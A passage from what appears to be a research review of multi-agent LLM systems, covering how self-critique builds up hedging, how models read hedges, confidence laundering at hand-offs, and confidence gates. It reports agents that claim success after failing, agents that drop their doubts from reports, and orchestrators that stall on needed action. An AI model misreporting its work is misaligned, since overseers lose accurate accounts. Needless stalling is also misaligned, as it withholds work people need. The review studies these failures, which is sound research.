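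Agents that reasoned instead of interacting with the software failed more often, but this is also a correlation, and a difficult fault could cause both long deliberation and an unsuccessful fix. Higher total reasoning effort, by contrast, was associated with more successful fixes. OpenAI's o1 fixed 29.1% of the faults at high effort, for $1,400, and 21.0% at low effort, for $400. When the researchers ran the low-effort version twice and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it fixed 27.3% for $800.

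These are old models, and current agents are far better at such work, so the numbers are weak evidence of how common the problem is today. The pattern still resembles the recorded Devstral episode, in which the Planner with self-critique consulted the Analyst less often. If critique does harm by replacing consultation, better labels for doubts won't help.

### Critique with an outside check

The case for critique is much stronger when the agent can test its doubts by running code or looking up a source. For example, the agent can check the server's backup schedule for the unfamiliar program, then withdraw the alarm if the program is listed or report a probable intrusion with more confidence if it isn't. Either result is more useful to the orchestrator than "this may be a false alarm".

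Without such a check, making the critic harsher may not help. *Grounding SWE-Agent Decisions in Architecture-0 Design* (2026) had agents look for hidden problems in software designs using text alone. The agents found the problems in textbook cases but tended to agree politely in harder ones. When prompted to be more adversarial and to estimate quantities such as delays, they produced plausible fabrications. An invented problem backed by numbers could do more damage in a hierarchy than a vague caveat, because an orchestrator has more reason to believe it.

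Agachan and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their laptop reports. They advise designers to trigger a revision only when a check fails or a required part is missing, not because a manager thinks the work could be better. They point out that a study favoring hierarchies used questions with short answers, which a supervisor can check easily. Their experiment didn't test this rule, and the specifications were already almost perfect, so the rule couldn't have improved them much.

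A check also takes time, which the network-defence teams did not always have. It is worth making only if its result could change the decision and the decision can wait.

### How much support the links have

There is fair evidence that critique adds qualifications in one situation, when another agent orders a revision. With self-critique, the effect varied by model. Llama became less confident, Qwen became more confident, and reasoning models mostly confirmed their original answers. A designer would therefore have to measure whether a critique step makes a particular model hedge.

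The claim that such doubts carry little information holds only in some cases. It fits the small Qwen model's confidence scores and the expert questions, where Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded right answers almost indiscriminately. It doesn't fit GPT-4.1's revisions, and it is plainly wrong for the logic puzzles. Doubts seem most likely to be uninformative when the agent can't check them, as when a sub-agent critiques a report without looking anything up.

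Kumaran and colleagues' experiment indirectly supports the claim that a consuming agent can't tell doubts from warnings, since Gemma gave weight to the opinion of an adviser that was only guessing. But Gemma had exact information about the advice's source and accuracy, so it erred in weighing the advice, not in confusing one kind of message with another. None of these experiments tests whether caution adds up from agent to agent.

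## Experiments on how agents read each other's doubts

An orchestrator can tell an empty doubt from a real one only if the sub-agent reports them differently. The sub-agent could vary its wording, such as "possibly" instead of "probably", or the reasons it gives. But models choose hedging words loosely, and different models interpret the same word very differently. Doubts can also disappear before they reach the orchestrator, which leads to overconfidence instead of over-caution.

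### How well hedging words track confidence

A model might write "perhaps" where a person would write "almost certainly", but a reader who knew how the model used the word could still learn something from it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore judged each model's hedges by that model's own usage. They gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain.

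To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, the researchers had it answer the same question several more times, and a second model counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If 2 out of 10 did, the confidence was 80%. They averaged this figure over all the sentences that contained a particular hedge. The method measures how consistent a model's answers are, so a model can repeat the same mistake every time and still get a high confidence score.

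Within a dataset, the average confidence behind a hedge predicted the confidence behind new sentences using that hedge with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different dataset, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. For several models, the confidence behind a given hedge was also higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. An orchestrator that has learned what a sub-agent means by "probably" on easy tasks could therefore misjudge it on hard ones.

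Different hedges also had similar average confidence levels. For Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation of these averages was 17% of their mean, so if the mean were 80% confidence, most hedges would average between about 66% and 94%. Larger models tended to use hedges more consistently, but the averages for their hedges were even closer together.

Much of the information about a model's confidence lay in whether it hedged at all. When Liu and Cohan ranked expressions by confidence and counted "no hedge" as one of them, the rankings agreed well across datasets, with an average correlation of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.39, although one small Qwen model's ranking stayed consistent. Liu and Cohan did not test self-critique, but their results suggest that a critique step that hedged almost every report would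 remove most of this information, leaving only the weaker signal from the choice of hedge.

People also hedge for reasons unrelated to probability. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that speakers hedge to be polite, especially towards managers and others of higher status, and to limit the blame if they turn out to be wrong. In the paper's own tests of five commercial models, hedging depended heavily on the subject and the conversation, and calibration errors reached 44%.

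Asking for a percentage instead of a word doesn't obviously help. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several ways of obtaining confidence from 23 versions of open models in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, models' stated percentages were the worst calibrated, hedging words were better, and internal probabilities for the answer options were best. When mid-sized models answered without options, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 49 points for hedging words and 54 for internal probabilities, so neither was very useful.

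### What probability a reader attaches to a word

Human annotators judged the confidence in Terranova and colleagues' study, so it doesn't show how one model reads another's hedges. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, come closer by using a lottery to test how a model interprets phrases like "possible". The model chose between a stated chance of winning $100, which ranged from 5% to 95%, and a chance described only by such a phrase. Wang and colleagues took the phrase's probability to be the stated chance at which the model chose each option half the time.

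The table shows their results for four of the seven models, with the human readings they took from earlier research.

| Phrase | People | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 98% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Likely | 80% | 65% | 42% | 50% | 46% |
| Possible | 60% | 55% | 36% | 4% | 4% |
| Uncertain | 50% | 3% | 35% | 4% | 3% |
| Unlikely | 25% | 3% | 33% | 3% | 3% |

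The models roughly agree on the order of the phrases but not on the probability each one implies. Llama hardly separates the bottom three, and puts even "highly unlikely" at 33%. Since the lowest stated chance was 5%, the readings of 3% and 4% mean that a model usually chose a 5% chance over the phrase. This could reflect a low estimate, a tendency to avoid vague odds, or both, and the experiment can't separate the two.

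Suppose these readings carried over to incident reports, and a defender should restore a server whenever the probability of intrusion exceeds 8%, as when a needless restore is a twelfth as harmful as a missed intruder. Qwen2.5-32B would restore the server after a report of a "possible intrusion", but GPT-5 Mini would not. If the report said "intrusion, possibly a false alarm", Qwen2.5-32B would be less inclined to restore than GPT-5 Mini, because it would give the chance of a false alarm serious weight and GPT-5 Mini would give it almost none. Replacing the orchestrator's model could therefore make a team more or less cautious even if its sub-agents wrote the same reports.

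Human readers don't provide a firm standard either. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. They also cite evidence that people take the word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse, for example when it refers to deafness rather than insomnia.

Models interpreted full sentences less reliably than short phrases in Wang and colleagues' tests. Qwen2.5-7B preferred a stated 15% chance of winning to an option worded "It's extremely certain to win". With some long phrases, a model's preference switched back and forth as the stated chance rose, so the researchers could not assign the phrase a single probability. They dropped these phrases from the main experiment. Sub-agents write their reports in full sentences, so the table probably understates how erratically other agents would interpret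 them.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the percentages in 35 other lotteries with phrases and found that the models' choices changed, mainly in how they weighed losses and probabilities. This is weaker evidence because the phrases were sometimes poor matches for the percentages. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" replaced 10%, although the model had treated that phrase as meaning 46%. The researchers adjusted their calculations for such gaps, but the reworded lotteries still differed from the originals.

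A designer could convert hedges into numbers before the orchestrator sees them. Terranova and colleagues tried this with 560 expressions that people had rated. They predicted how people would read a new expression by looking up the most similar rated ones, with an average error of 7.5 points. A Llama model they trained for the task was off by 18 points, perhaps because it had so few training examples. The conversion makes readings consistent, but it doesn't add information that the hedge lacked.

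### Answers marked down for sounding unsure

Experiments with model judges, which score other models' answers, test more directly how a reader reacts to an empty hedge. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Llama 3 70B compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. It favored the stronger model 58.6% of the time when neither answer contained hedges. The figure fell to 22.8% when the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to the stronger model's answers without changing their content.

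A hedge that carried no information therefore reversed the judge's usual preference. If an orchestrator compares recommendations in the same way, it will tend to favor an unhedged proposal over a hedged one, whether the hedged proposal is to restore a server or to wait. The judge is an old model, and the comparison included no hedges that pointed to actual mistakes, so it didn't test whether the judge would penalize those even more.

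A more recent experiment includes both kinds of case, though with users instead of sub-agents. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measures how often models give in when a user disputes their answer, separately for users who are right and users who are wrong. It uses two quantities from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability to detect a signal from their readiness to report one. If H is the rate of giving in to users who are right and F the rate for users who are wrong, then

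d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the model can't tell the two kinds of user apart. A lower c means that it gives in more readily to both.

Under plain pressure, GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded to 39.5% of users who were right and 2.8% of those who were wrong. When users persisted, the rates rose to 82.8% and 21.3%. Persistence made the model more willing to concede to both groups (c fell from 1.08 to −0.07) but no worse at telling them apart (d′ rose slightly, from 1.63 to 1.72).

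An orchestrator that stops too often could have the same problem. It might recognise empty doubts and still stop because it needs so little reason to. The result also shows that a current model can tell sound objections from unsound ones when it can check them against what it knows. An orchestrator often can't check them, because only the sub-agent has seen the evidence.

### How a hand-off can erase doubt

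Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that agent systems usually fail by losing doubt, rather than by spreading it as in a deliberation cascade. They call this confidence laundering. An agent may hesitate between several answers, but the next agent needs a search query, a completed field or a decision, so the first passes on a single result. That result then becomes a premise for further work, and its tidy form makes it look more reliable than it is.

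One of their examples is the question of where the composer of the soundtrack to *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, so an agent may be unsure which one the question refers to. If it reports only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, it leaves out the ambiguity, and a checker would find nothing wrong with either statement.

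Their formal account treats the agent's state before it commits as a probability distribution π over possible outputs. The hand-off is a function Φ that selects a single output. Suppose there are three possible search queries:

| State | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | What the next agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (π₁) | 95% | 3% | 2% | Query 1 |
| Nearly undecided (π₂) | 36% | 34% | 30% | Query 1 |

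The two states have 0.33 and 1.58 bits of uncertainty, out of a maximum of 1.585 for three options. But they produce the same output, Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂), so any estimate g that the next agent makes from the output alone must be the same for both. A more capable orchestrator could notice that a query looks weak, but it still couldn't tell from the query how close the sub-agent had come to choosing another.

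Shi and colleagues tested how well different hand-offs preserve signs of doubt. They had a very small model, Qwen-1.5B, search the web and answer questions that require facts from several sources. They ran it 20 times per question, grouped answers with the same meaning, and counted the model as uncertain when its answers were spread widely across these groups. A separate predictor then used the hand-off to predict whether the model had been uncertain. The table shows how well the predictor ranked uncertain cases above certain ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

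| What the predictor received | Ranking score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The answer alone revealed little about the model's uncertainty, and a score added less than a description in words. In a related set of 600 questions, the model was highly uncertain on about 79%. If the mix was similar here, always guessing "uncertain" would have been as accurate as reading the description. Passing on internal data worked best, but many commercial models don't expose it, and agents built on different models may not be able to use it.

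These results support the claim that hand-offs lose information about doubt. They are weaker evidence about the effects of that loss, because the reader was a predictor trained to detect uncertainty, not an agent deciding what to do. In a separate comparison, language models were less overconfident when an uncertainty signal accompanied the earlier output, which is consistent with the loss affecting later models.

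Agents' final reports often show too little doubt as well. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines cases in which an agent claims to have completed a task when the state of the environment shows that it failed. In tau2-bench, a test of agents in customer-service roles, such claims accompanied 3% of failures in one domain and 45–48% in others. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the share reached 75.8% among coding agents that explicitly reported their status. It is unclear from the records whether the agents had doubts and left them out. Some may never have noticed the failure, and one reasoning model's traces often contained reasons for counting the task as complete instead of checks that it was.

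Laundering can also produce over-caution. At one step of the recorded Devstral episode, the ActionChooser had a doubt about waiting but omitted it from its confident recommendation, so the Planner never saw it.

### What discussion loses

Details can still disappear when agents talk at length instead of filling in a form. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements and marked those that could change a reader's judgement. They divided the facts among agents, assigned each agent an initial position for or against, and had them discuss the case for three rounds. Another model checked which facts still appeared in any agent's output.

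By the end, the groups had lost between about a fifth and nearly three-quarters of the critical facts, depending on the model, the material and who could read whose messages. GPT-4.1 lost the most. On the news stories, its agents lost 67.8% of critical facts when they could all read one another's messages, but 19.2% after three rounds without any exchange, so most of that loss came from interaction rather than repeated rewriting.

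The surviving facts were more abstract than the lost ones, averaging 2.73 versus 2.33 on a scale where 5 is the most compressed. In 58.4% of news cases and 64.5% of moral dilemmas, a model judged that the surviving facts supported a misleading picture. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved their disagreements but saved few facts. A group of models from three developers kept 59.8% of critical facts, compared with 35.7% for a mix of GPT versions.

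Wan and colleagues also had groups discuss moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The groups got 19.2% of them wrong. This figure is hard to interpret because, with only these cases, discussion could introduce mistakes but not correct any.

The study tracked facts rather than doubts, so it doesn't measure how often a qualification survives. But a useful doubt usually depends on a detail. If summaries favor abstract statements, they could turn a warning the orchestrator can act on, such as "nobody has checked the server's backup schedule", into "some uncertainty remains", which gives it nothing to act on. Wan and colleagues suggest that systems should track caveats explicitly, but they did not test this.

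### When doubt builds up and when it vanishes

The same team can accumulate doubt at one hand-off and lose it at the next. The table lists the conditions that seem to affect which happens.

| Condition | Doubt tends to build up when | Doubt tends to vanish when | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Agents write free text with room for reservations | A form accepts only an answer or a score | A predictor recovered more of a small model's uncertainty from words than from a score; the effect on an orchestrator's decisions is inferred |
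| Next agent's task | It revises work after criticism | It summarises or seeks agreement | Hedging grew in revised business reports, and facts disappeared in discussions; the loss of doubts themselves is inferred |
| Sender's instructions | They ask for possible faults | They ask for a finished result | Agents often report success after failing; the role of the instructions is inferred |

Free text lets a sub-agent express doubt, but whether it does so depends on the model and its instructions. A strict form can also preserve doubt if it has a field for what the sub-agent has not checked.

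Which failure does more harm depends on the consequences of acting and waiting. Suppose a report of an intrusion is right 70% of the time, and the orchestrator lets each doubt multiply the odds of a mistake by 3.5. One doubt lowers its estimate of an intrusion to 40%, two lower it to 16% and three to 5%. If needless action and a missed intrusion would do equal harm, the threshold for acting is 50%, and a single unfounded doubt stops the orchestrator. With the 8% threshold for a restore that does little harm, it takes three. The lower threshold protects against unfounded doubts only if the orchestrator knows how much harm each mistake would do, which Bogdanov and colleagues' prompts did not state.

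Losing the doubts in a report is more dangerous when a mistaken action would do more harm. If needlessly shutting down a production line does 12 times as much harm as leaving a real intruder alone for another turn, the team should shut it down only when the probability of an intrusion is above 92%. A report that is right 70% of the time then calls for another check, but a hand-off that shortens it to "intrusion confirmed" could lead the team to stop the line. The threshold comes from arithmetic, and nobody appears to have measured whether language-model orchestrators adjust to such differences in harm when they read a hedged report.

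### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have put both unfounded doubts and genuine warnings into sub-agents' reports and measured whether the orchestrator tells them apart. The closest study of orchestrators is a security benchmark, *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026). It found that orchestrators acted on a risky response in 72.0% of cases even when another sub-agent contradicted it. This suggests that orchestrators give genuine warnings too little weight, but the benchmark has no unfounded doubts for comparison.

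The missing test would use reports already known to be correct or mistaken. One version of each report would have no caveat. Another would add "this may be a false alarm", equally often to correct and mistaken reports. A third would add a specific reason to doubt the finding, such as "the program's name and running times match the server's backup job", mainly to mistaken reports. The researchers would record how often the orchestrator acts and ask it how likely an intrusion is.

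Three invented results, using the d′ measure from *Correction or Manipulation?*, show why both rates matter:

| Orchestrator | Holds back after a genuine warning | Holds back after an empty doubt | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 0.17 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| C | 98% | 65% | 1.67 |

A and C both hold back after most empty doubts, but only A fits the claim that the orchestrator "cannot distinguish" them from warnings. C distinguishes them as well as B does but needs less reason to stop. Clearer labels might help A, while C probably needs better information about the harm delay causes. The experiment also needs reports without a qualification, because an orchestrator that holds back on 75% of those hasn't reacted to the empty doubt.

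Labeling each doubt with its source, either self-critique or a check of the server, would show whether the problem lies in the format or the model. If A's d′ rises sharply, the original hand-off left out information the orchestrator could use, and if it doesn't, the model is failing to use what it receives. Running the test with and without the orchestrator's own critique would also show whether that critique makes the orchestrator hold back more.

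The hardest cases would be doubts that sound specific but have no basis, such as a claimed match with a backup job that doesn't exist. An orchestrator couldn't identify this kind of doubt from its wording, and in this example would need access to the backup schedule. A test that used only vague doubts would be too easy, since self-critique can also produce detailed objections that are wrong.

The test needs only single decisions, not whole episodes, so it would take fairly little compute. Detecting a difference as small as A's, between 80% and 75%, would take roughly 1,100 reports of each kind at the usual statistical standards. Detecting one as large as B's would take only a few dozen. The doubts should come from real self-critiques where possible, because phrases researchers invent may be easier to recognise than the ones sub-agents write.

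## Tests of less review: one reviewer, or review only at low confidence

An orchestrator that can't tell empty doubts from real ones would do better if it received fewer empty ones. A designer can reduce their number and keep self-critique by having one agent do all the critique, or by having agents critique only low-confidence answers. Nobody appears to have tested either remedy in a hierarchy known to have deliberation cascades, but experiments on related designs give some idea of when each might help.

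### One reviewer for the whole team

In centralised deliberation, the sub-agents report their findings without critiquing them. The orchestrator collects the reports, drafts a decision, critiques the draft once and acts. In the network example, only the orchestrator would ask whether the unfamiliar program could be a backup job.

In this design, sub-agents write no critiques that could add qualifications or build up caution over several rounds. The orchestrator also knows where the doubts about its draft came from, since it wrote them. The team uses fewer tokens, and the designer has one critique prompt to tune instead of three.

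The drawback is that the orchestrator reviews only the sub-agent's report, not the evidence behind it. Suppose the sub-agent saw a log entry showing that the program first appeared last night, but left it out of the report. The sub-agent's own critique might have caught the omission, but the orchestrator's cannot. Sub-agents can reduce this problem by attaching their evidence, though the orchestrator then has more to read.

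Centralising critique also won't help if the orchestrator's own critique causes the delay. Bogdanov and colleagues recommend centralising it, but it is unclear whether the Planner in their baseline hierarchy already used self-critique.

### Central checks and the growth of errors

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared team structures on a much larger scale in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure, with the same tools and matching budgets. In their independent teams, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks it. In decentralised teams, the agents debate. Hybrid teams combine an orchestrator with some direct exchange between agents.

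Kim and colleagues report that errors grow 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the run records, and are not counts of wrong answers. The share of tasks that fail differs much less. The fourth column of the table shows each structure's average failure rate divided by the single agent's.

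| Structure | Growth of errors in the run records | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44.3 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 |

Kim and colleagues put the ratio for teams at about 1.1 to 1.3, a little higher than their average success rates imply. Either way, a central check seems to prevent the loss from joining unchecked outputs, but it doesn't make the team better than one agent. Teams that debated without a central reviewer did about as well. In a statistical model of performance, error growth had no significant effect once other measures of coordination were included (p = 0.66). This is weak evidence that error growth doesn't matter, because each structure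 has a single value for it across all benchmarks, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other differences between structures.

The averages also combine very different results across tasks. Centralised teams raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could search different sources in parallel. In a planning task based on Minecraft, they lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%. The orchestrator assigned recipe lookup, inventory checks and crafting to separate agents, although one agent could do all of it in three turns. The planning result doesn't hold for every sequential task. Network defence also consists of ordered steps, yet the hierarchy without critique beat the single agent there for most models.

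On a web-research benchmark, centralised teams with strong sub-agents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with the reverse, in all three model families. A good reviewer apparently can't make up for poor reports, which counts against putting all the effort at the top.

The experiment supports a central check over no check. It doesn't show whether self-critique by the sub-agents does harm, because the researchers never compared runs with and without it.

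### Debate against simpler methods

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared three forms of deliberation with a single decision by one judge. Five small models each drafted answers to the same 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o read all five drafts at once and picked the best. In the most elaborate form of deliberation, agents defended the drafts in a structured debate before GPT-4o chose a winner. In the other two, GPT-4o mini ranked or scored the drafts. The baseline won 82.5% of the time, the debate 13.8%, the ranking 3.2% and the scoring 0.6%. The debate used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the baseline.

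These are win rates, not accuracy. They add up to about 100%, which suggests that each question had one winner among the four systems. GPT-4o picked the baseline's answer and also judged the final comparison, so it was often judging its own earlier choice. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with 68.4% of its verdicts. Scoring all four systems against the benchmark's reference answers would have avoided this problem. The result fits the idea that one reviewer that sees every draft can replace a more elaborate process, but the sixfold gap is not a reliable measure of its advantage.

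*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) did measure accuracy. Ten copies of a small model answered a question, revised their answers twice and voted. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and reasoning before revising. In the isolated self-correction condition, each copy saw only its own previous answer. A third condition replaced the other copies' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone changes the result.

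| Questions and model | One copy, one answer | Isolated self-correction | Unrelated reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen | 25.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Mathematics, Ministral | 24.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Mathematics, Llama | 19.7% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Hard exam questions, Qwen | 57.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Hard exam questions, Ministral | 53.7% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
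| Hard exam questions, Llama | 46.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

Debate never beat isolated self-correction and used at least twice as many tokens. Self-correction's lead was statistically significant for Ministral on both sets of questions and for Qwen on the exam questions. For Qwen on the mathematics questions, the researchers tested debate only against the unrelated reasoning, which did significantly better. The differences for Llama were inconclusive.

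The best method in this study had all ten agents critique their own answers, so reading the study as support for centralised deliberation would be a mistake. That method scored well above a single first answer in five of the six cases, although voting must account for some of the gain. The harm appeared when agents read one another's reasoning. In the mathematics debates, Ministral agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time. A deliberation cascade involves both self-critique and reading other agents' reasoning, and Bertalanič and Fortuna's results suggest that the reading is more dangerous, at least for small models answering questions with a fixed answer.

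They also gave one isolated agent ten times the usual output allowance to check its own work. It matched or beat the full debate, leading by 6 percentage points with Qwen on the exam questions. Of these comparisons, this is the closest to a single reviewer, but the agent was reviewing its own answer with all the evidence in view, whereas an orchestrator reviews other agents' reports.

Both studies compare debate with simpler methods, but neither moves self-critique from sub-agents to an orchestrator. Supporting the advice to centralise would require testing that move with the same team and tools.

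### How a confidence gate works

A confidence gate keeps self-critique available but limits when agents use it. It usually works like this:

1. An agent produces an answer, and the system estimates the probability that it is correct. The estimate can come from a percentage the agent states, from the model's internal probabilities or from how often repeated attempts agree.
2. The system compares the estimate with one or two thresholds.
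3. It accepts an answer above the upper threshold. It reviews an answer in the middle, then returns to the first step with a new estimate. Below the lower threshold, it escalates the answer to a stronger model or a person, or discards it.

Designers can put the gate before a review, where it controls whether an agent critiques its answer, or before the hand-off, where it controls whether a finding reaches the orchestrator. A gate that wrongly skips a review leaves a wrong answer unreviewed, though the orchestrator still sees it, while one that wrongly blocks a hand-off can keep the orchestrator from receiving a real warning.

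The best threshold for a review depends on how good the reviewer is. Let c be the probability that the first answer is right, r the share of wrong answers that a review repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. A review changes the chance of a right final answer by

(1 − c)r − cs,

which is a gain only if c < r / (r + s). If the review also causes a delay that does k times as much harm as a wrong answer, the threshold drops to (r − k) / (r + s).

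The values of r and s come from the self-correction experiments described earlier. The table uses the same two values at every level of confidence, which is a simplification.

| Model and task | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Right answers spoiled (s) | Review pays when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1, science questions | 22% | 14% | 60% |
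| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning, open-ended | 14% | 24% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning, multiple choice | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert questions | 12% | 77% | 13% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 should therefore review every logic puzzle, but hardly any expert question on which it has some confidence. GPT-4.1's first answers to the science questions were right 66% of the time, which put them above the threshold on average. Reviewing all of them lowered accuracy, but reviewing only the low-confidence ones could have raised it.

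Delay has a large effect on the confidence threshold for review. If the delay from reviewing one of GPT-4.1's answers were a tenth as harmful as a wrong answer, the threshold would fall from 60% to 33%. In network defence, where one step of delay can do serious damage, a well-set gate would rarely allow a critique. The right threshold depends on the task, so a designer who copies one from another system will probably get it wrong.

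### Tests of gates

In *CascadeDebate*, Chang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) placed gates between increasingly expensive stages. A small model answers first. If its confidence is too low, four copies of it answer in different roles, such as an experimental scientist or a misconception detector, and vote. If too few of them agree, the question goes to a larger model, then to four copies of that model and finally to a person. A separate threshold can send a very uncertain question straight to the person. The system uses people's answers to adjust its thresholds over time.

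With Llama models, the system answered 86.4% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 68.2% for an ordinary cascade from the small model to the large one to a person. With Qwen models, the extra votes helped on three of the five benchmarks but lowered accuracy on the other two, from 96.2% to 92.0% on easy science questions and from 89.8% to 85.8% on harder ones. The Qwen models already did best on those two sets, so there were fewer errors for a vote to correct.

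Thresholds learned during use improved accuracy by a relative 21% to 52% over a fixed threshold of 0.6. But Chang and colleagues assume that the person is always right, so any change that sends more questions to the person raises accuracy, and the published cost settings appear to penalize this only lightly. Four copies of the larger Llama model got only 64% of the medical questions right by themselves, so the person probably supplied much of the gain beyond that. The experiment shows that thresholds can adapt to a task, but not how much the agents' own review improved.

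A design much closer to the hierarchies in question is HASSUM, which Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026) describe in *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*. Its orchestrator checks whether a worker's answer is stable before using it. The system samples four more answers to the same prompt, sorts the five answers into groups with the same meaning, and calculates their semantic entropy:

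H = −Σ p(Cᵢ) log p(Cᵢ),

where p(Cᵢ) is the share of answers in group i. H is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. A second measure, semantic density, is higher when the answers lie close together in a numerical representation of meaning, and it tends to drop when they are vague. The orchestrator accepts an answer if its entropy is at most 1.1 and its density at least 0.8. Otherwise it usually asks again, tries another worker or consults several.

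The entropy threshold is rather lenient. Five answers split two, two and one among three meanings have an entropy of about 1.05, so they pass. This may partly explain why density gave warnings more consistently.

| Benchmark | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 25% | 61% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 19% | 41% |
| Yes-or-no questions that need several facts (StrategyQA) | 70% | 78% |
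| Following instructions (IFBench) | 47% | 55% |
| Long deductions (MuSR) | 73% | 74% |
| Law (MMLU-Pro Law) | 56% | 55% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96% | 93% |
| Facts from several sources (MuSiQue) | 55% | 45% |
| Facts from several sources (HotpotQA) | 68% | 54% |

The gate helped most where workers gave vague or unstable answers. On the two benchmarks that require facts from several sources, asking again corrected few mistakes and overturned many right answers. Most results come from single runs on 100 to 500 questions, so the small differences in the middle of the table are weak evidence.

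Passing the gate also didn't guarantee that an answer was right. In a test run that used density alone, a worker wrongly named Andrew Mellon as the founder of the University of Pittsburgh, and its answer failed the gate. A second attempt with a simpler prompt repeated the mistake and passed. On the same benchmark, using either measure alone gave worse results than using no gate, so the gain evidently required more than extra rounds of questions.

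When Knowlton and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the worker, average entropy on StrategyQA fell from 0.95 to 0.06, while the system's accuracy stayed about the same. Such a gate would rarely interrupt a strong model, which would suit a designer worried about over-caution, but it would also miss any mistake the model makes every time.

HASSUM could make a deliberation cascade worse if agents critique themselves before the gate measures their answers. A critique that makes answers vaguer would lower their density, and the orchestrator would respond by asking for more work. Measuring stability before the critique would avoid this. Knowlton and colleagues did not include a self-critique step, so this is only a prediction.

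### Thresholds derived from costs

The systems above mostly set thresholds by trial or from feedback. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* derives one from the costs involved. While a small model writes its answer, a program keeps updating B, the probability that the finished answer will be right. A larger model would be right with probability q. Escalating costs γ, a wrong answer costs L, and each of the T − t remaining steps costs κ. Escalating now therefore costs γ + (1 − q)L on average, and finishing costs (T − t)κ + (1 − B)L. Escalation is cheaper when

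B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

Near the end of the answer, the last term vanishes. If the larger model is right 90% of the time and the penalty for escalating is 15% of the penalty for a wrong answer, the small model should escalate when its confidence is below 75%. If delay raised the escalation penalty to 60%, the threshold would fall to 30%. The formula ignores the value of waiting for more evidence, so it makes the small model escalate too readily at the start. A fuller version corrects this by working backwards from the final step.

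At this threshold, the extra loss from relying on an estimated probability is at most L times the average gap between the estimate and the probability the evidence supports. Calibration therefore matters more than a clever rule. In a simulation, making 30% of failures look like successes lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. Although the system then needed more help, the share of answers it escalated fell from 47% to 37%.

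In a small test, two Qwen coding models attempted 257 programming tasks. The smaller model solved 62.3% alone and the larger 80.9%. A gate that stopped unpromising answers partway through reached 74.7%, with slightly fewer generated tokens than the small model used alone. But the larger model's tokens cost more, so this doesn't really save money. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, so even a perfect gate would not have helped with those.

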